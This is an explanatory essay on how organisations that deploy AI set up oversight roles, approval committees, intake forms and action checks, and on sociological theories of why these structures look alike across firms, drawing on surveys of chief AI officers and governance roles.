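# How organisations that use AI build oversight roles, approval gates and checks, and why these look alike

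## What organisations must decide and check when they use AI

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what the systems may do, who is accountable for them, and how to check whether the results are right. Banks, hospitals, public bodies, software firms and AI developers have built similar arrangements for this: a committee that reviews proposed uses, an executive with AI in the job title, a register of systems, a step at which a person has to approve, and software that blocks some actions. Yet a hospital that wants a tool to draft discharge letters has little else in common with a bank that wants one to sort complaints. Sociologists were asking why different organisations develop similar structures long before AI, and they still disagree.

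Most of these organisations did not build the AI they use. A developer trains a model and offers it for sale or free use. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, so a developer is also a deployer when its engineers write code with the company's own model. A deployer that buys its AI usually cannot see how the developer trained the model and cannot retrain it. It can control where it uses the system, which data and tools the system can reach, and what its staff do with the results.

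It also matters whether the system only answers or also acts. An answer, such as a text, a score or a picture, has no effect until a person or program uses it. An AI agent takes actions through software tools, such as editing files or issuing payments. If it issues a wrong payment, the money has already left the account. The distinction is not always clear. If a program reads a credit score and declines the loan with no person in between, the score has the effect of an action, although the model produced only a number. A system that only gives advice also becomes an agent once somebody connects it to the payment system.

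### Three points of admission

Admission control is a check that an AI system, an action or an output must pass before it goes through. The term comes from computing, where a network or server tests a request before accepting it. An organisation can put such a check in three places. Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to handle refund requests.

Before deployment, the retailer can review the use case, which is one application of AI to a defined task. Somebody describes the task, the data, the supplier and the customers it will affect, and a reviewer approves the use case, refuses it, or approves it with conditions. One decision covers every refund the agent will handle, so the check takes little work. But the reviewer has seen only a description and perhaps some test results, not actual refunds.

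Once the agent is running, the retailer can stop a single action before it takes effect. If the agent proposes to refund £400 to a certain account, software compares the proposal with the order record and a spending limit, then allows it, blocks it, or passes it to a person with more authority (escalation). This check can use the facts of the refund, which the reviewer of the use case did not have. It has to be quick and mostly automatic, because the retailer saves very little if staff approve every refund by hand.

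The agent also writes documents, such as a letter explaining why a customer gets no refund or a monthly summary for the finance department. Someone needs to verify each document before the person it is meant for relies on it. Verification means checking, with evidence, that the output meets a stated requirement, so the person checking the refund letter needs to compare it with the order record and the refund policy, not just judge whether it sounds plausible.

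None of these checks can replace another. A well-chosen use case can still produce bad refunds, and a spending limit does not stop a letter from misstating the customer's rights. But the checks depend on each other, because when an organisation approves a use case, it normally also sets the spending limit and decides which letters a person must read. The check on actions does not apply to a system that only gives answers, if no program acts on them.

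### What organisations already had

Few organisations built their AI checks from nothing. Software teams already had change control, which requires a programmer who wants to alter a running system to record the change, test it, have a colleague review it, and keep a way to reverse it. Privacy staff reviewed new uses of personal data, asking what the organisation would collect, why, and what could go wrong for the people concerned. Purchasing and security departments vetted suppliers before signing a contract. Checks on single actions, such as a second signature on a large payment, also predate AI.

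These procedures came under the governance of information technology (IT). *Toward AI Governance* (Papagiannidis, Enholm and colleagues, 2022) describes IT governance as a responsibility of the executive board and a formal way of aligning IT with business strategy. Data governance, which treats data as an asset to manage, developed alongside it.

Banks had a more specialised check for the statistical models they use to set prices and estimate losses. People who did not build a model validate it, which means they test whether it is fit for its purpose. American bank supervisors set out their expectations for this in a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced in April 2026.

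The three lines model is the most general of the older structures. It divides duties between those who run a risk, those who oversee it and those who audit both. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, publishes the current version and presents it as an update of the older "three lines of defence" (IIA, 2020). In the retailer's case, the customer service department is the first line and owns the risk because it runs the refund agent. Risk and compliance staff are the second line; they set requirements, advise and challenge. Internal audit is the third line and examines whether the other two are doing their jobs.

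This design relies mainly on two features. First, internal audit reports directly to the governing body, as the Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020) sets out, so the managers under examination do not control what the board hears. Second, the IIA holds the governing body ultimately accountable for governance, however much it delegates. The first and second lines both belong to management and are less strictly separated from each other than internal audit is from management. The Chartered IIA adds that the word "defence" was dropped because it suggested controlling and avoiding risk, whereas the revised model is also about creating value. The institute intends the model for organisations of every kind, which makes it easy to adopt for something new such as AI.

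### Why AI strains these structures

Change control assumes that a system will keep behaving as it did when it passed its test. Many AI systems give different outputs to the same request, and small differences in wording can change the result, so passing a test does not guarantee that later outputs will be correct. If a system errs once in 200 requests, and each error is independent of the others, a reviewer who tries 50 requests has about a 78% chance of seeing no errors (0.995^50). At 10,000 requests a month, the same system makes around 50 mistakes. A larger test gives a better estimate of the error rate but does not identify which later outputs are wrong, so organisations have reason to keep checking outputs after a use case has passed.

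Repairs are also less predictable. Papagiannidis and colleagues cite Microsoft researchers who found that the parts of an AI system can show "non-monotonic" errors, meaning that improving one component does not reliably improve the whole system. The researchers also found that tracking versions of data was harder than in ordinary software.

An organisation approves a vendor's AI service at one point in time, but the supplier may later replace the model behind it. Because the organisation's own code hasn't changed, its change control process doesn't start, and the product in use may differ from the one the purchasing department vetted. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, which postpones the problem. A deeper problem is that many commercial AI tools learn from the data of all their users. Camille Endacott and Paul Leonardi, who study technology in organisations,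 argue in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism* that no single organisation can fully understand the data from which such a tool is learning.

A purchase order, a software release or a new database triggered the older reviews. A new use of a general-purpose AI tool needs none of these. An employee whose firm has approved a tool for drafting emails can use it that afternoon to rank job applicants without submitting a form. Shadow AI, the use of tools that the organisation has not approved, is a better-known problem, but a new use of an approved tool escapes review just as easily. Intake, the step at which somebody describes and records a proposed use and sends it to the right reviewer, now depends on employees recognising that they are starting a new use.

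Bank supervisors have shown some of the same unease. The 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes that phrase from the parallel bulletin of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator. The exclusion doesn't show that validation fails for these systems, but it leaves banks to work out for themselves how far the old method applies.

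### Why the structures might look alike

The simplest explanation for why organisations look alike is the functional one, that they face the same problem and few solutions to it work. A similar view was standard in organisation theory when the Stanford sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan challenged it in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). As they summarise it, work that grows larger and more technically complex needs more coordination, formal structure provides that coordination, and organisations with such structure outcompete those without it. For AI, the argument would be that every deployer faces variable outputs, changing models and unannounced uses, and that there are few ways to deal with them.

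If shared problems are the cause, the structures should appear wherever those problems occur, even where no law requires them. Checks on actions should exist where AI agents act, but not where systems only answer questions. They should be strictest where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. Organisations that have never heard of each other should arrive at similar designs, and a firm should drop a check once it stops catching anything. People tend to forget that this explanation also requires evidence that the structure reduces the harm and that other designs do worse.

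Meyer and Rowan doubted that formal structure controlled work as the theory required. Earlier researchers had repeatedly found a wide gap between the organisation chart and the work. Staff broke rules, managers did not carry out decisions, and inspection was too vague to coordinate much. If formal structure does not control the work, efficiency cannot fully explain why so many organisations adopt the same structure.

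They argued instead that organisations adopt certain offices and procedures because society at large believes a proper organisation has them. They called such beliefs, which may be true, rationalised myths. Each is a rule about the right means to an end that people accept without checking its results. An organisation that follows the rule gains legitimacy, which brings money, trust and better odds of survival, while one that does not looks negligent. For example, economic forecasts help to make a firm's plans legitimate to investors even if nobody reads or believes the forecasts, and they let managers show after a failure that they had been prudent. An AI ethics committee could serve the same purposes.

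In such an organisation, general rules fit particular work badly, and close inspection would expose the misfit. The organisation resolves this by decoupling, which means letting its formal structure differ from what its members do. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague, avoid collecting data on results, and trust that everyone is competent. Meyer and Rowan did not think this fraudulent. People who believe in the structure often make things run informally. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether the arrangement does good or harm overall.

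Meyer and Rowan's argument predicts that organisations in the same industry will have similar formal structures but quite different practices. AI committees, for example, would have matching charters but differ in whether they ever turn a proposal down, and few organisations could say whether their committee had prevented an error. The gap between formal structure and practice would also be wider where outputs are hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan placed organisations along a range, from producers whose output customers can easily evaluate to schools and government offices whose output is difficult to appraise. By that reasoning, checks on AI-written code would keep testing the work itself, because code either runs or crashes, while checks on AI-written policy advice would tend to become a formality.

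In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983 and reprinted in a 2000 collection, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the force behind bureaucracy. Once organisations form a recognisable field, with the same regulators, peers and experts, managers who try sensibly to change their organisations make them more alike. DiMaggio and Powell called this process institutional isomorphism ("isomorphism" means sameness of form) and traced it to coercive, mimetic and normative pressure.

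Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation cannot ignore. Law is the clearest source, but political influence and the expectations of the wider culture also count. If law is the cause, oversight structures should appear first in the countries and sectors where it applies, cluster around its key dates and use its terms. The bank guidance allows a small test of whether supervisors drive these structures. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, so banks somewhat above that figure should differ from banks somewhat below it by more than their size would explain. The guidance excludes AI agents, so a bank that sets up validation for them is not simply following it. Dependence on another organisation can also be coercive. A small supplier, for example, may build whatever its largest customer demands.

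Mimetic pressure is the tendency to imitate others under uncertainty. When nobody knows what good AI oversight looks like, copying a respected organisation is defensible and takes less effort than thinking the problem through. If organisations copy for this reason, oversight structures should spread from well-known examples, and fastest where people are least sure what works. Organisations should also copy features that make little sense in their own setting, such as a research laboratory's review board in a firm that only buys office software. Such copying is hard to explain by the problems that organisations share.

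Normative pressure works through the professions. Auditors, privacy lawyers and risk managers learn similar methods, belong to the same associations and take those methods from employer to employer. Two firms in different industries that both have auditors oversee AI should therefore resemble each other more than two firms in the same industry where auditors oversee it at one and engineers at the other. The three lines model may well have spread this way, since the IIA, a professional body, wrote it and offers the paper in more than two dozen languages.

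A simpler explanation is that organisations adapt the oversight structures they already have. They add a few questions about AI to the privacy form, or an item to the change board's agenda. The design then reflects the organisation's past more than the technology. If this is right, we would expect banks to treat AI as a model to validate and software firms to treat it as code to review. Different kinds of organisations would resemble each other mainly in what they all had before, such as vendor approval. Inherited checks that don't suit AI would also be evidence, such as a yearly review of a system that its supplier changes every few months. Papagiannidis and colleagues, who interviewed 15 people at three Norwegian energy firms, took their starting categories for AI governance from research on information governance. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because researchers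 who bring old categories to interviews are likely to find them there.

Sharing suppliers may also make organisations' oversight more alike. Endacott and Leonardi argue that AI tools make organisations more alike from the inside, because a tool that learns from everybody's data applies what suits the average user. For example, an email program may offer the same stock phrase to everyone who begins "I hope". Their argument is conceptual and concerns everyday work practices, not oversight. If it extends to oversight, firms that buy the same AI platform would get the same approval screens and logs, so their oversight should look similar even across different sectors and countries.

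More than one of these explanations can be true at once, as Meyer and Rowan said of their own and the functional one. *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling*, a later review of this research, describes a sequence in which a structure begins as an answer to a widely felt problem and becomes a myth once people believe it is the proper answer. The same kind of committee could therefore be functional in the first firm to set one up and ceremonial in a much later adopter. If so, structures should fit the problem more closely in early adopters than in late ones. Adoption dates can mislead, though, because firms often prepare for a law before it takes effect, so a structure that predates a law may still be a response to it.

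Looking for similarities also risks missing differences. *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (Beckert, 2010) criticises three decades of this research for concentrating on convergence and overlooking how institutions diverge. The Norwegian firms are a modest example. They shared a country and an industry, and the researchers chose them partly for their similar AI teams. Yet the interviewees included a chief AI officer at one firm and the head of an AI department at another, while the nearest equivalent at the smallest firm was a head of analytics. An explanation of why AI oversight looks alike should also account for such differences.

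Direct tests are scarce. In *New institutional theory and AI*, Rudko, Bashirpour Bonab and colleagues (2024) surveyed research that applies these theories to AI and called it "almost non-existent". Much of the evidence therefore has to come from when the structures appeared, whose wording they use, who staffs them, and how often they block anything.

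## New oversight roles and the authority they hold

It is hard to tell from a job title what its holder can stop. If the retailer's refund agent starts paying the wrong customers, one manager may be able to switch it off, while another can only ask that manager to do it. To compare the new AI roles, it helps to ask what each holder decides, whom they report to and what they can stop. They may be able to refuse approval, withhold money or halt a running system, but few can do all three.

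### What each role decides and can stop

The chief AI officer has the most prominent of the new titles, though the role's duties are the least settled. The IBM Institute for Business Value surveyed more than 600 of these officers in early 2025 for *Chief AI Officers cut through complexity to create new paths to value*. They set AI strategy, direct its implementation, manage budgets and plan how staff will adopt the tools. They said their organisations had created the post mainly to drive strategy and speed up adoption, so their first job is to promote AI. Still, 61% controlled the AI budget, which lets them stop a project before it starts, and 57% reported to the chief executive or the board.

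A year later, the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) recommended giving the chief AI officer authority over "AI priorities, standards, and funding gates" while line managers stay accountable for business results. At the retailer, the officer could refuse to fund the refund agent, but the head of customer service would answer for the refunds. However, an officer whose success depends on AI spreading through the company has little incentive to turn projects down. The three lines model would separate promoting AI from deciding which projects to reject.

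A responsible AI lead works closer to the projects, turning general principles such as fairness or human control into tests and documents that a project team has to complete. The lead might decide what evidence the retailer's team must collect about wrongly refused refunds, and might recommend against a launch. The approval procedure determines whether that recommendation is binding.

An AI risk or compliance officer checks a system against the law and the organisation's own limits. Taylor Root's *How to make your first AI governance officer hire*, a recruiter's guide, places the AI governance officer of a British financial firm in second-line risk, compliance or the data office, reporting to the chief risk officer or general counsel. Elsewhere in British business, the role usually sits in the legal, data or technology department. The difference matters because an officer who reports to the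 chief risk officer can object to a system without going through the executive who wants it.

A governance committee brings together people from several departments to judge proposals that none of them could judge alone. It can refuse a use case or attach conditions if its charter allows it, but it is badly placed to stop a running agent because it acts only when it meets. Morrison's *AI Governance* reports a survey of 130 executives by the Conference Board, a business research group. Of their companies, 52% had a central AI council or steering committee and 12% had no formal coordination. *Designing AI Governance Structures*, from the University of Technology Sydney, advises large organisations to begin with a dedicated structure that can make decisions centrally, and later to move the work into ordinary management. It also warns that without regular meetings and monitoring, such structures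 give only the appearance of governance, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by decoupling.

A board committee is further from individual systems. It asks management for reports and questions the risks and spending in them, and the full board can replace the executives if their answers are bad enough. The committee would probably hear about the refund agent only after something had gone badly wrong.

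The named owner of an AI agent has the narrowest role but can often prevent harm fastest. IBM's 2026 study advises companies to give AI systems more autonomy only where "accountability sits with a named business leader". The owner of a refund agent, for example, would decide which refunds it may issue and could suspend it within minutes if the company has given the owner access to the switch. Ownership is usually a duty within another job, so surveys of job titles tend to miss it. Staff who review outputs have less authority than owners, since they can reject a letter an agent wrote but can't suspend the agent.

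### New posts and added duties

Organisations typically gave AI governance tasks to existing staff first and hired senior managers later, according to Fuelle and Sentinella's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). The report draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 respondents by the IAPP, a professional association that began with privacy work and now also certifies people in AI governance. Its partner in the report, Credo AI, sells governance software. Of the organisations surveyed, 77% were working on AI governance, as were close to 90% of those already using AI. About half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, and 59% of privacy functions had gained responsibility for AI.

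Organisations have carried over privacy procedures as well as privacy staff. Fuelle and Sentinella describe organisations that add questions about AI to their existing privacy assessments, as one would expect if organisations mostly adapt what they already have. But people who answer an IAPP survey are likely to work in privacy, so its results would make privacy departments look central to AI governance even if they were less important in other organisations.

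Data departments have also gained authority. Deloitte's *Chief Data and Analytics Officer Survey Finds CDAOs Acting as AI 'Trailblazers'* (March 2026) reported that 78% of chief data and analytics officers felt AI had given them more power as decision makers. The law firm Robinson+Cole, in JD Supra's *The State of AI*, summarises a survey of nearly 110 large companies, 90% of which had a chief data officer. Most of the companies without a chief AI officer left AI to the chief data officer or to a combined digital and AI office. Organisations that do create a chief AI officer post often fill it from their own staff, as they did for 57% of the chief AI officers in IBM's 2025 study.

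Adding AI duties to existing roles costs little and gives the work to people who know the organisation, but it can leave nobody clearly in charge. Among the IAPP's respondents, 44% said the lack of a clear mandate was an obstacle to reporting on AI governance, and 35% said the function lacked representation at senior levels.

There is less information on how many people do the work. IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025) uses a newer survey, from April to June 2025, but separate publications cover team size and budgets. Some figures on team size come from a survey of job roles in 2026.

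### The survey of 351 organisations

Few researchers have both counted these posts and asked what power they hold. Frimpong et al. did so in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, a preprint posted in February 2026. A peer-reviewed version followed in the journal *Businesses*, but the figures here are from the preprint.

There is no register of organisations with AI governance posts, so the team spent seven months building a list from company websites, job advertisements, professional networks and annual reports. They searched for phrases such as "responsible AI lead", "AI governance committee" and "CAIO" (chief AI officer). An organisation qualified if it used AI or showed some interest in governing it, for example by recruiting for one of these roles. The team then emailed the questionnaire to senior managers and encouraged them to pass it on. Searching by job title tends to find organisations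 that have those roles, so the results probably overstate how common the roles are. The researchers call their figures indicative and do not claim that the sample is representative.

Even in this sample, each role existed in only a minority of organisations. Converting the preprint's regional percentages into counts gives about 99 organisations with a responsible AI lead (28%), 93 with a governance committee or ethics board (26%), 45 with an AI risk or compliance officer (13%) and 39 with a chief AI officer (11%). About 23 had an AI ethics officer, and only eight had a specialist who audits algorithms.

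The regions differed a good deal. In North America 40.8% of organisations had a responsible AI lead, compared with 27.5% in Europe. Governance committees (38.8%) and chief AI officers (18.4%) were most common in the Asia-Pacific region, while none of the 32 African organisations had a chief AI officer. In Latin America and the Caribbean the most common post was the AI risk or compliance officer, at 27.8%, though that is only ten of 36 organisations.

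Europe did not rank first for any of the six roles, even though the European Union has an unusually broad AI law. This is only weak evidence against the view that law produces these roles, because the comparison does not adjust for the organisations' size or industry, and the EU's AI Act does not require companies to create these job titles.

Of the 285 respondents who gave a valid answer about the authority of the top AI role, 58 (20%) said it could veto or approve systems. The largest group, 113 (40%), described the role as advisory but influential. Another 56 (20%) said its authority was limited to documentation or compliance, 39 (14%) called it symbolic, and 19 (7%) were not sure. The preprint gives a lower figure for the power to veto or approve, 16.5%, because it divides by all 351 organisations, including the 66 with no valid answer.

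The corrected figure is also uncertain. According to the preprint, all 285 answers came from organisations with at least one AI governance role, but its other results imply that only about 214 organisations had one. At least 71 answers must then have come from organisations without a formal role, unless the researchers counted roles differently in the two places. If all 58 vetoes belonged to organisations with a role, the share would be 27%. The results therefore suggest that between a fifth and a little over a quarter of top AI roles could block a system on paper. The researchers did not ask whether anyone in these roles had ever blocked one.

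When asked whom their organisation's top AI role reports to, respondents most often answered "not sure" (79 of 282 valid answers, or 28%), although the researchers had required them to know how their organisation governed AI. The board and the chief executive together accounted for 56 answers (20%), the chief risk officer for 48 (17%), the chief information or technology officer for 32 (11%), and an executive in human resources for 30 (11%). If senior managers do not know whom the role reports to, their staff are unlikely to know where to escalate a problem.

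Only 22 of 284 respondents placed the top AI role among the most senior executives, fewer than the 39 organisations with a chief AI officer. Missing answers may explain the gap, but some chief AI officers probably rank below the most senior executives. Sixty-five respondents (23%) reported a dedicated team of five or more people, 69 (24%) a team of two to four, and 13 (5%) a single person. In 56 organisations (20%), several teams shared the work.

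The researchers then sorted the organisations into four profiles using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar cases. Higher authority and resource scores mean more authority and more resources. Respondents rated their own organisation's maturity from 1 to 5.

| Profile | Organisations | Average number of roles | Share with no formal role | Authority | Resources | Self-rated maturity |
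|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutionalised | 79 (22.5%) | 1.76 | 1.3% | 3.51 | 3.10 | 3.81 |
| Operational | 113 (32.2%) | 1.23 | 5.3% | 2.78 | 2.21 | 2.57 |
| Symbolic | 87 (24.8%) | 0.33 | 66.7% | 1.46 | 1.11 | 1.92 |
| Absence | 72 (20.5%) | 0.00 | 100% | 0.06 | 0.00 | 2.94 |

The data do not fully support the group labels. The researchers describe the symbolic profile as governance that puts appearances above genuine compliance, but two-thirds of the organisations in it have no formal role that could create an appearance of compliance. Many may be doing very little. The 39 respondents who called their own top role symbolic are better evidence of decoupling. The researchers also chose four groups because four were easy to interpret. They used authority as one of the measures to form the groups, so it is not an independent finding that the institutionalised group has the most authority.

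Organisations without any AI role rated their own maturity higher, on average, than the symbolic and operational groups did. Perhaps people who have never tried to govern AI do not recognise the gaps in their governance. Some of these organisations may also govern it adequately through older functions. For example, a bank whose model validation team already tests its AI systems could truthfully report that it has no AI governance role. Others may have nothing to govern yet, since only 73% of the full sample used AI. The published figures establish only that at least 43 of the roughly 137 organisations with no formal role in any profile were AI users.

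### Why counts of chief AI officers disagree

In that survey, 11% of organisations had a chief AI officer, far below the 76% that IBM reports for 2026. IBM describes its figure as a rise from 26% in 2025, but the two numbers come from different studies. In 2025 IBM contacted more than 2,300 organisations to find chief AI officers to survey, and 26% said they had one. That is about 600 organisations, which matches the number of officers it surveyed. In 2026 it surveyed 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders. Their organisations had a median annual revenue or budget of $5.8 billion, and nearly four in five were publicly traded. Some of the increase may be real, but nobody can say how much, because IBM did not ask the same question of the same kind of sample in both years.

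Another reason for caution about the 76% is that every chief executive who had such an officer expected the officer's influence to grow by 2030. Unanimity among some 1,500 people is rare and suggests that the questionnaire's design affected the answers. IBM also sells AI products and consulting, and in the study it tells companies without a chief AI officer to appoint one now.

The survey of nearly 110 large companies that JD Supra describes found that 38.5% had a chief AI officer or an "equivalent", up from 33.1% a year earlier. Its author, the industry adviser Randy Bean, has surveyed senior data leaders at large companies since 2012. The respondents are chief data, analytics and AI officers (Werner, 2026, *Survey Finds Corporate AI Adoption Moves From Experimentation to Deployment at Scale*), so many of them have a personal stake in who leads on AI. Even a random sample this small would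 have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is larger than the year's increase.

The wording of the question can greatly change the result. Futurum Group, a research firm, asked who made the main decisions about AI. The answer was a chief AI officer at 29.4% of the organisations it rated most mature and 11.5% of the rest, or about 14% overall. FutureCIO's *54% of organisations have an AI leader, poll reveals* describes an older poll of more than 1,800 executives by the research firm Gartner. That poll counted anyone who was "head of AI" or an "AI leader", which includes many people who are not chief AI officers.

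| Source | Share | Who answered | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* | about 11% | Senior managers at 351 organisations, two-thirds of them with under 1,000 employees | A formal chief AI officer |
| Futurum Group | about 14% | Organisations at all stages of AI maturity | A chief AI officer who is the main decision-maker on AI |
| IBM Institute for Business Value, 2025 | 26% | More than 2,300 organisations that IBM contacted to find such officers | A current chief AI officer |
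| JD Supra | 38.5% | Data and AI executives at nearly 110 large companies | A chief AI officer or equivalent |
| FutureCIO | 54% | More than 1,800 executives | A head of AI or AI leader |
| IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026 | 76% | 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders, mostly at large listed companies | Someone in the position of chief AI officer |

Larger companies and looser definitions account for much of the spread. A separate post with that exact title is probably still uncommon in smaller organisations, and the evidence that most large companies have one rests on IBM's 2026 figure. Researchers could get a more reliable count by taking a fixed list of companies and checking published lists of executives to see who holds the title.

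A chief AI officer does not necessarily lead a company's AI strategy. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) reports a survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. Fewer than 10% of either group thought a chief AI officer should lead AI strategy. Most favoured the executive team as a whole, yet 47% of the chief executives and 39% of the board members said the chief executive led it in practice. These findings are compatible with IBM's count, because a company can employ a chief AI officer to run budgets and standards while the chief executive decides what AI is for. But they suggest that the title carries less authority than its sudden popularity might imply.

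In an IBM article on chief AI officers, Tim Crawford, who advises chief information officers, recalls a similar rush to appoint chief digital officers about a decade ago. Companies often hired them from outside, with mixed results. Some did not know the business well enough, and the chief information officer often ended up with their work. If the same happens with chief AI officers, imitation will look like a better explanation for the post than need. Need will look more likely if the post survives in companies that, unlike US federal agencies, are free to abolish it.

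### What boards disclose and what they know

Public companies rarely state that their boards oversee AI. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), by the governance data firm ISS, covers disclosures by 3,048 American companies. Of these, 245 (8%) disclosed board oversight of AI, 275 (9%) disclosed a policy on it, and 481 (16%) disclosed at least one director with specialised AI skills. Investors can therefore seldom tell whether a company has an AI policy or board oversight of AI. ISS goes too far in concluding that most companies are using AI in a "policy vacuum", because a company may have a policy that it has not published, and an audit committee may discuss AI under cybersecurity without mentioning it in a filing.

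ISS also emphasises that five sectors, including finance, health care and information technology, account for nearly 75% of the companies that disclose oversight. Those sectors contain a large share of American listed companies, so the figure alone does not show that their companies disclose more often than others.

Boards that oversee AI mostly assign the task to an existing committee. In the Conference Board survey that Morrison describes, the audit committee was the most common choice, though some companies have moved the task to technology committees since 2023. An audit committee is used to asking whether controls work and already hears from internal audit. A technology committee may understand the systems better but is more likely to discuss AI as an opportunity, which could leave less time to discuss risks.

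A lack of AI knowledge may limit either kind of committee more than its formal powers do. Only 23% of the Conference Board's respondents rated their boards as highly AI literate. In BCG's survey, 75% of board members considered their understanding of AI level with or ahead of their peers', but nearly 40% of chief executives said their boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy. Chief executives are not neutral judges of the people who supervise them. Still, a committee that cannot assess what management tells it about AI has to rely on someone who can, which in most companies means internal audit.

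## How a proposed use of AI is approved

Many of the people in these roles first learn about an AI system from a written proposal. At the retailer, somebody in customer service would fill in an intake form for the refund agent, and the answers would determine who reviews it, how closely, and how soon the department hears back. Speed matters because employees can bypass a slow review by opening a chatbot in a browser.

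### What the intake form asks

A sponsored article published by the American Hospital Association (2026) describes how one health-care organisation reviews proposed AI tools. Proposers list a tool's data sources, the systems it has to connect to, the planned human oversight, the business owner, the cost and the supporting documents. Reviewers use these answers later. For example, if a retailer's refund agent reads customers' bank details, privacy staff need to see the proposal, and if it connects to the payment system, someone has to set a spending limit. Anyone proposing an agent should also state what it may do without a person's approval and whether the retailer can undo those actions.

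An approval form can cover the purchase of an AI tool but leave out much of the cost of using it. Digital Health Insights describes a health system's early radiology triage tools, which flag urgent scans and move them up the radiologist's list. The tools worked, but each one required physician training and new compliance arrangements, and any missed notification could have legal consequences. One of the system's leaders pointed out that the business case for approval included none of these costs.

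UTS, the Sydney university, recommends putting every AI use case through a single intake process and recording it in one register. Registers seem to lag behind committees. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, an open online book, cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had an AI steering committee but only 10% had an automated inventory of the tools in clinical use. Some of the others may keep a spreadsheet, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But in a hospital survey reported by the Advisory Board (2025), only 29% enforced AI policies on inventories and sign-offs, and 48% were still drafting their policies.

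### How the risk rating sets the route

The answers on the form determine a use case's risk tier. UTS gives three examples of triggers that should send a proposal to a higher level: possible serious harm to customers, the use of sensitive data, and the automation of significant decisions. It advises making such triggers explicit and verifiable. The person filling in the form usually wants a quick approval, so they may answer a question like "Could this harm customers?" optimistically. It is better to ask "Can the agent issue a payment without a person approving it?", because a reviewer can check the answer against the agent's permissions.

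UTS considers it best for large organisations to let business units approve low- and medium-risk uses within agreed limits and have a central body approve high-risk ones. The drug company AstraZeneca has an AI Resolution Board for high-risk uses and an advisory service that project teams can consult without starting a formal review.

Hospitals have faster approval routes too. The organisation in the American Hospital Association article sorts tools into five categories: clinical, operational, administrative, embedded in an already approved system, and potentially low-risk. Its fast track is open only to administrative tools that play no part in diagnosis, clinical decision support or other direct patient care. Memorial Sloan Kettering, an American cancer centre, has an "Express Pass" for selected models, according to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence governance in oncology* (2025).

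Categories like these are quick to apply but crude. Software that sends appointment reminders is administrative, yet a wrong date could make a patient miss a round of chemotherapy. The approval route should depend on both the department that uses the tool and what happens if the tool is wrong.

### What reviewers decide

Reviewers need evidence to support the description in the intake form. For the refund agent, that would mean results from tests on the retailer's own past cases, an explanation of how staff can override the agent, and a plan for reversing mistakes. Kaiser Permanente (2026), an American health system, describes this stage for an AI tool used in MRI scanning. Before launch, staff configured the tool for their clinics, tested its safety and effectiveness, and reviewed whether it was ready for widespread use. An accountable leader then made the final decision.

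At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, a committee votes on proposed AI tools. It endorses a tool only if every voting member present agrees, and at least six of the nine voting departments or units must attend. A single objection therefore blocks a proposal. If all nine units attended and each had an independent 5% chance of objecting, 37% of proposals would fail (1 − 0.95^9). Endorsement doesn't guarantee money or staff, which the tool's owner must still request from other bodies.

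A committee's refusal may not be final either, because others in the organisation may be able to ignore it. Duke-Margolis (2024), a health policy institute at Duke University, notes that executives or individual business owners may make the final decision to buy and install a tool.

Most decisions fall somewhere between yes and no. The committee in the hospital association's article can recommend approval, conditional approval or deferral, and it summarises its reasons in writing. A health-system executive told HealthLeaders that his committee recommends that a proposal go forward, go back for refinement or be refused. Deferral can have the same effect as refusal if the proposer gives up, which makes refusals hard to count.

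A conditional approval for the refund agent might allow refunds of up to £50 on one product line for three months. It might require staff to read every letter that denies a refund, and a named owner to report the number of wrong payments each week. The approval would lapse if the supplier replaced the model or the department wanted a higher limit. These conditions are useful because somebody can check whether the department has met them, which nobody could do with an instruction to "use the tool responsibly".

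A useful refusal is just as specific, so that the department knows whether it can reapply and what evidence it would need. The retailer's committee might refuse to let the agent handle complaints about injuries from faulty products, because no test shows that it recognises them, and invite the department to return with results from 500 past complaints. It might also refuse to let any AI system settle an injury claim, whatever the tests show.

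Few organisations publish how many proposals they turn down, but the University of Wisconsin's health system is an exception. The editorial *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* reports that the health system's framework had overseen ten AI integrations, the retirement of two tools and one decision not to integrate. In its first year, Memorial Sloan Kettering's committee registered, evaluated and monitored 26 AI models and reviewed 33 live nomograms (charts or formulas that estimate a patient's risk), according to the Scottsdale Institute's *Responsible AI Governance in Oncology at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center* (2025). These numbers are small, roughly what one committee can discuss properly.

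### FinCo and its review committees

A financial firm that expected far more proposals set up nearly all of this approval process and then had to redesign it. Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet interviewed 17 of the firm's leaders in 2025 for MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR). Their paper, *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, calls the firm "FinCo" to protect its identity.

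When generative AI became widely available in late 2022, employees across FinCo's business units began using unapproved tools to draft client messages, summarise reports and write marketing copy. Executives worried about data breaches and regulatory violations, so they quickly began setting up formal controls. Data, IT and ethics staff agreed on principles, including privacy by design and no automated decision-making. The board then asked for a comprehensive AI policy, which took close to a year to develop and involved hundreds of people.

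FinCo also created AI Review Committees with members from several departments. Regional committees considered proposals rated low or medium risk once a month, and a corporate committee considered those rated high risk once a quarter. For experiments, the firm built FinGPT, an internal gateway to approved language models, with built-in logging and filtering.

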